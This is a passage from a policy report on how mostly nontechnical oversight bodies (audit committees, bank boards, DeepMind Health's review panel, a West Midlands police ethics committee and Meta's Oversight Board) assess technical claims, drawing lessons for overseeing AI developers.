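This calculation probably makes relying on a single adviser look better than it is, because judges who usually heard the truth would presumably become less suspicious and easier to fool. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A panel that fears approving a dangerous system should want someone to argue against the developer, even if the developer is nearly always right.

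Judges varied a lot in skill. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that is luck, since the researchers picked out the best judges after seeing the results. When judges were at least 95% confident in their answer, they were right in only 88% of human debates, so appointers may do better to test how well candidates judge an argument than to ask how confident they feel.

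*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment, moved from texts to claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between AI systems than after hearing a single AI adviser. The single adviser reduced accuracy most among judges who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%. In the debate group, the accuracy of judges with similar beliefs rose from 64.2% to 71.1%. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, so a panel's growing confidence after a series of briefings from one developer is weak evidence that it has understood them.

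The 2026 experiments are less encouraging. Judges in Carro and colleagues' debates did only modestly better than chance, and the rigged debates often misled even the most confident judges. Having an opponent helps judges on average, but a skilled speaker can still exploit the way people reason.

Both debaters in the 2023 experiment also had access to the same text, while outside critics of AI companies often lack access to what the developer has. A critic who has not seen the developer's test results can point out that a claim lacks support, but usually can't produce the result that disproves it. To benefit from an opposing expert, a panel has to get that person the same access as the developer's speaker, or find the opponent among the developer's staff.

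### Plain language, training and time

An opposing expert is also little use if nobody can understand the argument. The mock jurors always heard two scientists disagree, yet a stronger CV made the worker's scientist more convincing when he spoke in jargon. It didn't when he spoke plainly, even though his opponent still used jargon. So a panel with nontechnical members should ask for each important claim in ordinary language. A developer that writes its own simple version may leave out an inconvenient qualification, so somebody technical needs to check it against the original, as the four biology students did for the experiment. That takes one expert a few hours, far less time than training every member.

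Training seems worth having because it could help a panel with the many simpler questions that come before it, and perhaps with recognising which questions are not simple. Two and a half weeks of economics did not measurably help judges with the hardest cases, and there is no reason to expect a similar course on machine learning to let a lawyer find a subtle fault in a safety test. The antitrust data do not show how long such a course should be, because Baye and Wright compared judges who had taken the economics course with judges who had not, rather than courses of different lengths.

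People probably defer less when they have more time to examine a particular claim. Cooper and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people under time pressure relied more on shortcuts and paid less attention to the arguments. Canen and Iaryczower's simulations of shorter question time on FDA committees suggest the same.

The evidence that long service helps is weaker. On the FDA's device panels, members who had attended more meetings were somewhat more likely to vote against approval, but antitrust judges did not measurably improve with practice. The 32 ethics committee members in the 2003 survey had served an average of 8.4 years, and 78% still wanted more education.

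## Financial experts on company boards

A panel can recruit someone who already has the skill instead of training its nontechnical members. American companies did this on a large scale after a run of accounting scandals led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The audit committee of a listed company is a group of at least three directors who oversee its financial reports. The act required all of them to be independent of management. It also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to make each company disclose whether its audit committee included a financial expert.

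The SEC's 2003 rule requires a company to name its financial expert or explain why it has none, so it does not strictly require an expert. According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), the share of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that named at least one financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% a year later. Some of these experts were existing directors who were newly given the title, but nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

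### Who counts as an expert

The SEC first proposed to define a financial expert as someone who had prepared or audited accounts. This definition drew more comments than any other part of the proposal, mostly that it was too narrow. Small companies feared that they would not find anyone who qualified. Companies in industries with unusual accounting, such as oil and insurance, might have had to recruit from a competitor.

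The final rule also accepted people who had analysed or evaluated accounts, or had actively supervised those who did any of this work. An investment analyst may never have prepared a company's accounts but spends much of their time looking for weaknesses in them, so the SEC was accepting something close to interactional expertise. It also dropped the requirement to know a particular industry's accounting. But it still required one person to have all the necessary attributes, and did not let a company combine the knowledge of several members.

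Under the rule, naming an expert also does not add to that person's legal duties or reduce anyone else's. The other directors therefore have no legal excuse for leaving the accounts to the expert, though they still might do so.

### Whether the experts improved the accounts

Investors seem to have expected accountants to help. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards*, examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, all before the new rules took effect. Prices reacted positively when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when the member had broader financial expertise. The reaction was concentrated in relatively well-governed companies. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, which covered 136 appointments between 1990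 and 2001, also found a positive reaction to financial expertise. But these reactions measure only investors' expectations, because they came before the new members had done any work on the committee.

Research on misstated accounts comes closer to measuring what the experts did. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) cites three earlier studies, of 44 companies that had committed fraud, 87 that had faced enforcement action and 159 that had corrected their published accounts. All three found less financial expertise on those companies' audit committees. But these studies also used data from before the law took effect, when companies were freer to choose their audit committees. Honest managers may have been more willing to appoint somebody who could check their work.

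Badolato and colleagues then examined 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008, when companies were under pressure to add experts. The average share of experts on an audit committee rose from 48.7% to 59.5%, or roughly two members out of four. About 2.8% of company-years involved an irregularity, meaning that the authorities alleged intentional misconduct or the company settled a lawsuit over its accounting. Having more experts made no significant difference to this rate. But companies with more experts on the committee had less of a milder kind of manipulation, in which managers use the discretion that accounting rules allow to make results look better.

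The researchers suspected that expertise works only when managers respect the person who has it. They compared audit committee members with the company's chief executive and finance chief on three measures of status: seats on other public boards, seats on private boards and degrees from elite universities. Companies with high-status committees were between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity, a large effect given the average rate of 2.8%.

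The 0.5-point figure applies only to an unusual committee, however. It combines an increase of 2.1 points for high status with a reduction of 2.6 points for high status and expertise together, which is the full reduction for a committee made up entirely of experts:

2.1 − (2.6 × 1.00) = −0.5 percentage points

At the sample's typical share of experts, about 54%, the same estimates give:

2.1 − (2.6 × 0.54) = +0.7 percentage points

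This is rough, because the underlying model is not linear, but it suggests that status does not reduce irregularities until around four fifths of the members are experts. The study better supports a narrower claim, that expertise helps more on a high-status committee than on a low-status one. Even that held only for people who had supervised the preparation of accounts, such as former chief executives, and not for accountants, whom investors had preferred.

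Neither expertise nor status measurably affected how often honest accounting errors occurred. If committee members were finding mistakes in the accounts, those errors should have become rarer too. Any benefit therefore probably comes from managers deciding not to manipulate the accounts when committee members might understand what they had done. In an earlier study that Badolato and colleagues quote, the chair of one audit committee said no member could be expected "to be able to sniff out fraud."

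People who find a problem may still fail to get it corrected. Auditors at Arthur Andersen detected numerous misstatements in the accounts of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, but gave way when the company refused to change them. In a lawsuit against another firm, Ernst & Young, a court found that its auditors had uncovered virtually all of a client's accounting violations, and blamed their "seeming spinelessness" for what followed. An AI oversight panel could fail in the same way if its technical members found a flaw in a safety test but could not make the developer act on it.

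### Bank boards before the 2008 crisis

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. Many reformers after the crisis took nearly the opposite view and blamed bank directors who did not understand finance.

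A 2011 summary of their earlier working paper gives more detail on commercial banks between 2003 and 2008. Large banks accounted for most of the result. Those with more financial experts entered the crisis with lower Tier 1 capital ratios, meaning they had a thinner cushion of shareholders' money to absorb losses. They did not have more exposure to real estate. Weak evidence suggested that their shares did better in the year before the crisis, but over the whole period they did significantly worse.

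A powerful chief executive who wanted to take risks might have picked experts who would approve them. Minton and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none. A bank with a complicated business may also need more experts on its board, which would link expertise to risk even if the experts had no influence.

If the experts did have influence, they may have understood the risks and accepted them for the shareholders' sake. A hypothetical example shows why shareholders might want this. A bank owes $95 million to depositors and other lenders and must choose between two investments. The safe one will leave it with assets worth $103 million. The risky one is equally likely to leave it with $120 million or $80 million.

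| Investment | Average value of assets | Average left for shareholders | Average loss to lenders or their insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $103 million | $8 million | $0 |
| Risky | $100 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |

The risky investment is worth less overall but more to the shareholders, who receive $25 million if it succeeds and lose only what they put in if it fails, while somebody else bears the rest of the loss. A director who owes a duty to shareholders has a reason to vote for the risky investment if they understand this table, and may be more cautious if they don't.

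Alternatively, the experts may have shared the bankers' outlook. Minton and colleagues suggest that directors familiar with complex financial products might be more comfortable letting a bank use them, but leave the choice between the two explanations to later research.

Some other studies support the idea of a shared outlook. Almandoz and Tilcsik, in *When experts become liabilities*, studied local banks and counted directors as experts if they had spent most of their careers in banking. They argued that a high proportion of such directors would do most damage when decisions were most uncertain, such as when a bank was growing fast. IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz works, reports that their data covered more than 1,300 US community banks over 17 years, and that banks with boards dominated by banking experts were more likely to fail. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons*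 found that, under uncertainty, financial experts processed information worse than other people did.

Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck studied 200 German cooperative banks in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015). Here too, banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk, and they did not perform better. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no outside investors trading their shares, so pressure to please the stock market can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

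The right design for a panel depends on which explanation is correct. If the experts knowingly took risks for shareholders, adding expertise under the same duty would make matters worse, and the remedy is to change what members must protect. If they shared the bankers' blind spots, a new duty would not be enough, and the panel would also need members from outside the industry.

Other evidence partly supports the idea that experts serve whatever goal their job gives them. Most studies link financial expertise on audit committees, which exist to keep the accounts honest, to more honest accounts. Bank boards also have to earn a return for shareholders, and financial expertise on them was associated with more risk. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found that performance improved significantly at those whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which means deciding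 how much risk the bank should take. This also suggests that a board's stated aim matters, though these banks may have improved their management in other ways at the same time. None of these studies tested the idea directly by giving similar experts different goals and comparing the results.

### Whether a board needs an AI expert

Boards are now having a similar argument about AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. But 81% rated a fit with the board's culture as very important in their next recruit, while only 27% said the same of specialised expertise. Kervin (2026), in *The era of the generalist board director is over*, reports that three corporate governance veterans told a Canadian conference that boards cannot treat AI as someone else's problem.

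In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advise caution about reserving a board seat for an AI expert. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualities of a good director. Those with the expertise have often worked in the technology industry for a long time and may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers. The other directors may defer to the expert too much and stop learning about AI themselves. The partners also think very few companies depend on AI enough to need such a seat, but they add that none of this should deter a company that has found a good candidate. Developers of advanced AI are obviously among the few companies that depend on AI that much.

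The evidence is most relevant to the shortage of candidates. Companies had also complained that financial experts were scarce, but a year after the SEC's rule, nine in ten large companies had named one. *Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the MSCI Institute, found that the share of boards with an AI expert rose from about 15% to 25% between December 2021 and June 2025, in a sample of 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries. Only 286 of the 14,528 directors in the sample were AI experts, but most of them sat on only one corporate board, so they were not yet badly overstretched.

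Companies found their financial experts after the SEC had widened its definition of the term, but there is no agreed definition of an AI expert. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a report that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. Tufford and colleagues put the US figure at about 25%, even though they counted only experts who met four further conditions. The trade magazine Business Chief (2026) notes that a retired telecoms executive and a specialist in AI governance can both claim "technology experience". For this reason, some investors want companies to describe directors' technology skills more precisely, according to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*. Edwards (2019) proposed fuller disclosure of directors' expertise, modelled on the financial-expert rule, to encourage companies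 to appoint experts.

There is less evidence that other directors defer to a lone expert. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, call this risk "authority bias" and base their claim on interviews with directors who help choose new board members and on research into group decisions. They also warn of "board washing", in which a company advertises an expert director to distract from what it is doing. Both dangers are plausible, but the available data suggest that boards often fail to use their technology experts.

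*Digitally Savvy Boards*, a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology briefing by Woerner, cites a 2019 study in which companies with three or more "digitally savvy" directors did better financially than companies with none, but companies with one or two did not. One board chair said that a single such director "didn't change us much" and that two mostly talked to each other, but that with three, digital matters came into every conversation. Tufford and colleagues found that the condition AI experts most often failed to meet was having a role, such as a committee seat, that would let them influence the board. Neither study measured deference directly, but directors who deferred heavily to an expert would presumably have given that expert a committee seat.

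After fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders sued the company's directors. Shapira and Nili describe the 2021 settlement, in which Boeing agreed to appoint one new director with expertise in aircraft safety and to ensure that at least three directors had experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

Woerner's figures on company performance are striking but weak evidence about oversight. In 2024, companies with three or more directors who were savvy about AI and other digital technology reportedly had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the rest were 3.8 points below it. The researchers searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US companies for 162 words. When they reused their 2019 word list, 72% of boards qualified as savvy and the link with performance disappeared. It returned when they switched to newer terms such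 as AI. Successful companies may be quicker to attract directors with fashionable skills, and the companies with savvy boards were also much larger. Return on equity also measures profit relative to shareholders' money, so a bank can raise it in good years by holding less capital, as banks with more financial experts did before the crisis.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI expert on a board makes the other directors less likely to learn, though many directors know little about AI anyway. In one survey cited by Axios, 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and in another, only 17% of boards had a plan to teach their directors about it. Evidence on industry ties comes mainly from other fields, such as the FDA committees, where members with ties to drug companies were often also the best informed. To address a similar problem, the SEC asked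 for general accounting knowledge instead of experience in the company's own industry. An AI developer's board could likewise look for someone who has evaluated safety-critical software elsewhere.

Gesser and colleagues note that directors can instead rely on managers and outside experts. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, protects directors from lawsuits when they rely in good faith on reports from company officers or carefully chosen experts, but those reports can still be wrong. A retailer's technology chief can probably give the board a fair account of a chatbot the retailer bought from another company. At an AI developer, however, the officer who reports on a model's safety belongs to the management whose claims the directors are supposed to check. In a foreword to the MSCI Institute paper, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests that an independent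 AI expert could report to the board regularly. This avoids the problem if the board chooses the expert itself.

Tufford and colleagues count a director as an effective expert only if the director owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares or is subject to a policy on share ownership. They treat this as a sign of motivation, which makes sense for investors who want directors to care about long-term profit. But owning shares in an AI developer would be a conflict of interest for someone judging whether its system is safe to release.

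## Three mostly nontechnical panels that examined technology developers

Company directors learn about a product mainly from the managers responsible for it. Three outside panels have looked more closely at what a technology developer built or ran, although few of their members were engineers. DeepMind Health, a branch of the AI company DeepMind, invited nine outsiders to review its work for British hospitals. West Midlands Police in England has a committee that advises on its predictive models. Meta funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. All three panels have published enough to show what their members asked, what answers they got and some of what they missed.

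### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, founded its health business and announced the review panel in February 2016. The main product, Streams, was a phone app that warned doctors and nurses when a blood test suggested sudden kidney damage. Streams used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula rather than AI to generate its alerts, though DeepMind expected to add AI later and was already researching systems to read eye scans and plan radiotherapy.

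Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the reviewers himself. He looked for people known in particular fields, such as clinical outcomes, who "could be angry and critical". They included a former member of parliament, a venture capitalist and senior doctors. The doctors counted as technical members only on medical questions.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report that members signed no confidentiality agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They were unpaid, but the company gave them £50,000 a year to spend on a secretariat and any outside experts they wanted. Their only duty was to publish a report each year. The head of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. But the reviewers could only advise and had no power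 to stop a project.

The panel reviewing DeepMind Health admitted that it could not assess the security of the company's systems itself. It asked three security companies for quotations and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the audit and visited the data centre. First Base found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and thought highly of DeepMind Health's software development practices.

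One of the minor weaknesses was that the app did not make users log in regularly, which might help a sophisticated attacker. The reviewers pointed out that the obvious remedy, demanding a password every time, could slow staff down in an emergency, and they suggested that the company consider fingerprints or voice recognition. They needed First Base to find the weakness, but they could judge for themselves how the remedy would affect staff on a hospital ward.

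The reviewers were less careful when they followed up. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that the company "has now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for another security audit that year. But in its reply, printed just above that sentence, the company described several of the fixes as planned and one as delayed by software that other people maintained. The company did argue that its design already reduced the risks, and the weaknesses were small. Still, the panel credited it with finishing work that it had only promised to do, an error that anyone who read the reply closely could have caught.

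### What the reviewers did not investigate

The biggest controversy about DeepMind Health concerned patient records. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind five years of identifiable data on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. An article in New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and the hospital and the company signed a clearer agreement that November.

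The reviewers hired a specialist lawyer and gave him access to the unredacted contracts. He concluded that DeepMind Health had acted only as a "data processor", which handles information on somebody else's behalf, and had not broken its agreements. The hospital was responsible for ensuring that the transfer was lawful. The reviewers had no authority over the hospital, so they said they would not comment further.

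The day before the reviewers published, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with data protection law when it provided the records. The reviewers later noted that she agreed with their lawyer, which was true on the question of who was responsible. But a patient would probably have cared more about whether the hospital should have handed over the records. The panel had a good lawyer and full access to the contracts, but its remit covered only one of the two organisations involved.

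DeepMind Health criticized itself more harshly than its reviewers had. It said it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, without enough accountability to patients: "We got that wrong and we need to do better." First Base's audit could not have exposed this problem, because a company can store records securely without having a right to them.

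The panel's other outside experts did find practical problems. Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy, noticed that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves. It also wanted changes to a button for answering the question "Will you see this person?" The only choices were yes and no, which the panel's experts thought could be ambiguous. By 2018 DeepMind Health had replaced the button with three options. This is one of the few product changes that readers of the panel's reports can trace to a particular objection.

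The panel hired nobody specifically to examine DeepMind's machine learning, although a statistician helped review the eye-scan project. Quartz reported that at the launch of the first report, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. That was one journalist's impression of a press briefing, but it fits the panel's choice of experts in law, security, medicine, patient involvement and ergonomics.

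### The question about Google

The reviewers asked their best questions in 2018, when they turned to the company's business model. They asked where DeepMind Health's money would come from, and whether Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google, or a new chief executive could order it to break a promise to patients. They recommended that the company find ways to keep its public commitments in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

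The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind Health said on its website that its data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services", but planned to use Google's cloud storage for its breast-screening project. They thought the storage was secure and probably harmless, but objected to the wording because a reader could reasonably think that the company had already broken its word.

In November 2018, five months after that report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google, and the panel ended. The reviewers had seen the risk clearly without any engineering knowledge, but they could only recommend that the company address it.

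By then the reviewers had also accepted some limits on their independence. They agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and to let its head of applied AI make the final decision on new reviewers. Each member would receive £6,157 a year, which the reviewers had proposed because the unpaid workload was unsustainable. These terms do not appear to have made the panel gentler, since the 2018 report is tougher on Google than the 2017 one. But a developer that can veto new members could use that power to make a panel less critical later.

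### A committee that reviews police models

The West Midlands committee started in 2019 and was the first of its kind in British policing. It advises the force's Data Analytics Lab, whose staff build statistical and machine-learning models. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the committee as a mix of police representatives, lay members, and academics in law, computer science, safeguarding, ethics and philosophy. The committee has no budget or powers of its own. The chief constable or the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, decides whether a project goes ahead.

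Members receive a briefing paper before each meeting. The analysts then present the project, and a police officer may explain how the force would use it. The committee has a fixed set of verdicts, including approval with major amendments and a request for more information. The meetings are private, but the commissioner publishes most of the papers.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) includes minutes from July 1, 2020, when analysts presented a proposed predictive model to a mostly nontechnical committee. The model would forecast how many knife attacks would happen in different parts of the region over the next four weeks. A member asked whether the police didn't already know where the hotspots were. The analyst replied that some of the broad locations had stayed the same for 20 years, and that the real value would be in finding less obvious places.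 Another member asked whether officers would use the forecasts to justify special stop-and-search powers.

The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information. It wanted to know how the analysts had checked the data for bias and what officers would do with the predictions. For the same reasons, it sent back a similar plan to forecast violent crime. Members gave conditional support to a third project, which would map the networks of "county lines" gangs, which exploit people to deal drugs along transport routes. They voted for major amendments because the model might lead police to treat exploited children as criminals.

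These are mostly questions about a model's purpose and effects, much as lay members of medical ethics committees focus on what a study will mean for its volunteers. But the minutes also record a technical objection to the knife-crime paper. The committee would have liked to know which variables the model used, how it handled the relationship between neighbouring areas and how well it predicted. It conceded that "this is not the forum to discuss these questions precisely", and suggested that a future paper might contain more detail.

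Someone on the committee knew what to ask, but the meeting was too short for an answer. It was scheduled to last two and a half hours and covered at least five of the lab's projects, which left at most half an hour for each. The committee was also about to interview candidates for a new member who specialised in data analytics. A specialist would help only if the committee found another occasion for the discussion it had just postponed.

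The committee has been good at reading promises closely. Earlier in 2020 the developers of a model for detecting modern slavery said there were "no plans" to share its output with immigration authorities. The committee replied, in a list of queries in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), that this did not commit them to withholding it. The committee also asked developers to describe a model's errors in plain numbers: how many people the model would flag, how many of those wrongly, and how many it would miss. They agreed to put this on the tool's home page.

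### The violence-prediction tool

The slavery model came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office and shared by several police forces. The project was also building a tool to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. It would give a risk score to everyone known to the police. A briefing that the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019) published for the committee described the tool as nearly ready for use.

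The developers believed that of every 100 people the tool rated as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. They then told the committee that the code contained a flaw. Their paper, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), says that the true figures were "significantly lower" and that they had since fixed the flaw.

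The paper does not name the person who found the flaw. But the committee heard about it from the developers, first in a short update and then in this submission, and nothing in the committee's published papers suggests that a member had spotted it. Members could hardly have done so, because a briefing reports what the code produced, and a reader can't tell from a figure alone whether it is wrong.

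A numerate member could at least have asked whether 54 in 100 was plausible. According to the developers' July paper, about 1.9% of the 400,000 or so people in the data were serious violent offenders of any kind. First offences with a gun or knife must be rarer than that. So the tool claimed to do at least 28 times better than picking people at random:

54% ÷ 1.9% = 28

That justifies asking somebody independent to rerun the analysis before the police relied on the tool, though it doesn't prove a mistake. The tool picked out only the 100 people it ranked as most dangerous, and a good model might do very well at that extreme. The committee had supported an independent academic evaluation of the slavery model. An evaluation of the violence tool would have had a fair chance of exposing the flaw if the evaluators had received the code and data as well as the results, but the committee had no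 money to commission one.

The developers' revised proposal shows how much a panel can still do with a document. They now suggested using the tool to narrow down lists that police had already drawn up. In a test on old data, the force's own method picked 65 people, of whom 24 (37%) committed serious violence within two years. The tool also flagged 29 of those 65, and 13 of the 29 (45%) committed serious violence in that time. The developers took this as a sign that the tool could help.

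However, the 65 people include the 29. It is more informative to compare the people whom the tool flagged with those whom it did not:

| People on the force's own list | Number | Committed serious violence within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Not flagged by the tool | 36 | 11 (31%) |

With so few people, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 30% of the time even if the tool were useless. The developers did call the results preliminary and said they would have to repeat the test several times. They also gave an example in which the tool identified 2,000 people at "elevated risk", of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence. This means that up to 1,400 of them would not, which is the kind of plain number the committee had asked for. None of these points requires access to the code, although checking the first comparison takes basic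 statistics.

A later paper from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2022) lists the serious violence work as paused. The committee, now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, has since taken on a wider role. In 2024–25 it reviewed large language models as well as predictive tools. In December 2025 West Midlands Police disclosed that it was using four machine-learning models.

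Oswald and colleagues based their study on 26 interviews and the committee's papers. They conclude that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, but only if senior leaders back it, officers explain how they will use a model's output, and members have time to understand the technical and legal issues. Their account of these conditions is more persuasive than their favorable conclusion, because Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began and Claire Paterson-Young has been a member. Their experience helps them see what hinders the committee, but they are not neutral judges of whether it works.

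### Meta's Oversight Board and a list it never saw

The Oversight Board has more power than either British panel. Meta must comply with its rulings on whether a post should stay up. Meta does not have to follow the Board's policy advice, but must respond to it publicly. According to The Verge (2022), the Board had 23 members in late 2022, many of them lawyers, journalists and academics.

Its longest investigation concerned a programme called cross-check. When Meta's moderators or software judge that an ordinary user has broken the rules, the company usually removes the post. But when the user was on a cross-check list, Meta left the post up while more senior staff reviewed it, sometimes several times. Meta said this prevented mistakes, such as deleting a journalist's report from a war zone.

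In 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the Board asked whether his account had received any different treatment. Meta mentioned cross-check for the first time in its answer. That September the Wall Street Journal showed how much Meta had left out, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Board concluded that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company then asked it for a formal opinion on the programme.

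The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* followed in December 2022. The Board had asked Meta 74 questions, of which the company answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. The Board also held four briefings with Meta and read what The Verge described as thousands of pages of internal documents.

Meta answered 78% of the Board's questions but never gave it the information it most wanted, the names on the lists. Meta said that handing them over would break privacy law. The Board took its own legal advice and disagreed. After almost five months, Meta supplied a table without names that gave each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it a "civic" account or a business partner. Most of those details were missing for a quarter of the Instagram accounts. The Board therefore could not tell whether dissidents in a given country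 had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

The Board still learned that posts from listed users waited more than five days on average for a final decision, and that one waited 222 days. A dedicated team made sure that every eligible government official was on the list, and businesses could qualify by bringing in enough money. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the posts that went through this review, roughly seven times as many per user as the rest of the world. The Board concluded that the programme, which Meta had justified on human rights grounds, mainly served the company's business interests.

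One case shows how much a panel can learn from a direct question. A football star had posted intimate images of another person without consent, and by one internal count people viewed them 56 million times before Meta took them down. The Board asked Meta how it had penalized the player. Meta disclosed that it had only removed the posts, although it would normally have disabled the account.

The Board also identified a gap in Meta's evidence, a finding that was close to technical. Meta judged cross-check by its "overturn rate", the share of cases in which later reviewers decided that a post had not broken the rules, and wanted this rate to be high. But the rate rises whenever a reviewer lets a post through, whether to correct a mistake or to avoid annoying an advertiser. The Board pointed out that Meta had not shown that it tracked whether the final decisions were right.

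Measuring the error rate would require someone to judge a random sample of posts again without knowing who had posted them. A sample of about 400 would give the rate to within roughly five percentage points. Judging posts is the board members' job, so they already had most of the expertise for this test. They needed the sample, and perhaps a statistician to draw it.

### What Meta adopted

The opinion made 32 recommendations. Meta said it would implement 26 of them (81%), 11 fully and 15 in part. It said it would assess whether one was feasible and take no further action on the other five.

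Some of those labels overstate what Meta agreed to do. The Board asked for a way for outside researchers to get unpublished data on the programme. Meta marked this "implementing fully", but promised only to "evaluate possible solutions". The Board also wanted at least two employees from different teams to approve each addition to the lists. Meta marked that "implementing in part", but said that involving more staff would cost too much and offered audits and quality checks instead.

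In other, more substantial responses, Meta committed to clearing its backlog of posts from listed users and, where it could, to separating accounts it protected for human rights reasons from those it protected for business reasons.

Three of the five recommendations that Meta rejected would have let outsiders see how the programme operated. Meta refused to mark the accounts of listed politicians and business partners, to tell people who reported a post that special procedures applied, or to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. It argued that marking accounts would make them targets and encourage people to game the system. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the first two recommendations, but it does not explain Meta's refusal to publish total views.

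Meta can also avoid the Board's advice by not asking for it. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that Meta did not consult the Board in 2025 before it overhauled its moderation policies and cut back professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta later asked the Board a fairly narrow set of questions about expanding the replacement, Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, to other countries.

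### Two members' advice to AI companies

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos, two lawyers on the Board, argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that developers of advanced AI should set up similar independent bodies to decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Under their proposal, the company could not withdraw a body's funding. Members would come from all over the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Each body would have a defined remit and a duty to act. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

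As evidence that the model works, they cite more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The cross-check responses are a reason for some caution about that percentage, since a promise to evaluate a proposal can count as adopting it.

Yoshino and Lemos's list would have helped DeepMind Health's reviewers, whose panel ended when its sponsor reorganised. But it does not include a right to see the company's data, a budget for outside testing or any technical members. These omissions are surprising because both are members of a board that spent a year trying and failing to get a list of names. They accept that AI raises different technical questions but argue that the problem of constraining a powerful company is the same. Their argument holds for independence and funding but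 is weaker for evidence, because anyone can read a disputed Facebook post, while a panel cannot tell whether a model is dangerous by looking at it.

### What reading could find and what needed testing

| Panel | Found by reading and asking | Needed technical work or data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | A promise about Google that did not match a project; no protection against Alphabet overriding commitments | Eleven security weaknesses, found by First Base; practical faults in the app, found by Hu-Tech |
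| West Midlands committee | A loose promise about immigration data; missing bias checks; no clear plan for using forecasts | The flaw in the violence tool's code, reported by its developers |
| Oversight Board | Commercial reasons behind a human rights programme; no measure of accuracy | Who was on the lists and how often the reviews were wrong, both still unknown when it reported |

These panels made important findings about weak promises, unclear purposes and missing evidence, but the published record contains no case of a member finding a fault in a developer's code or data by personally inspecting it. The police committee's questions about what officers would do with a forecast would have mattered just as much if the code had been correct.

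The panels differed more in the help and information they could get than in the questions they thought to ask. DeepMind Health's reviewers knew that they could not judge security, so they used their annual budget to hire an auditor who could, and the company was willing to open its data centre. The Oversight Board had legal advice, staff time from Meta and many documents, but no access to the accounts it was asking about. The West Midlands committee had no budget and worked from summaries, so it depended on the developers to report their own mistake, and they did report it.

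## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

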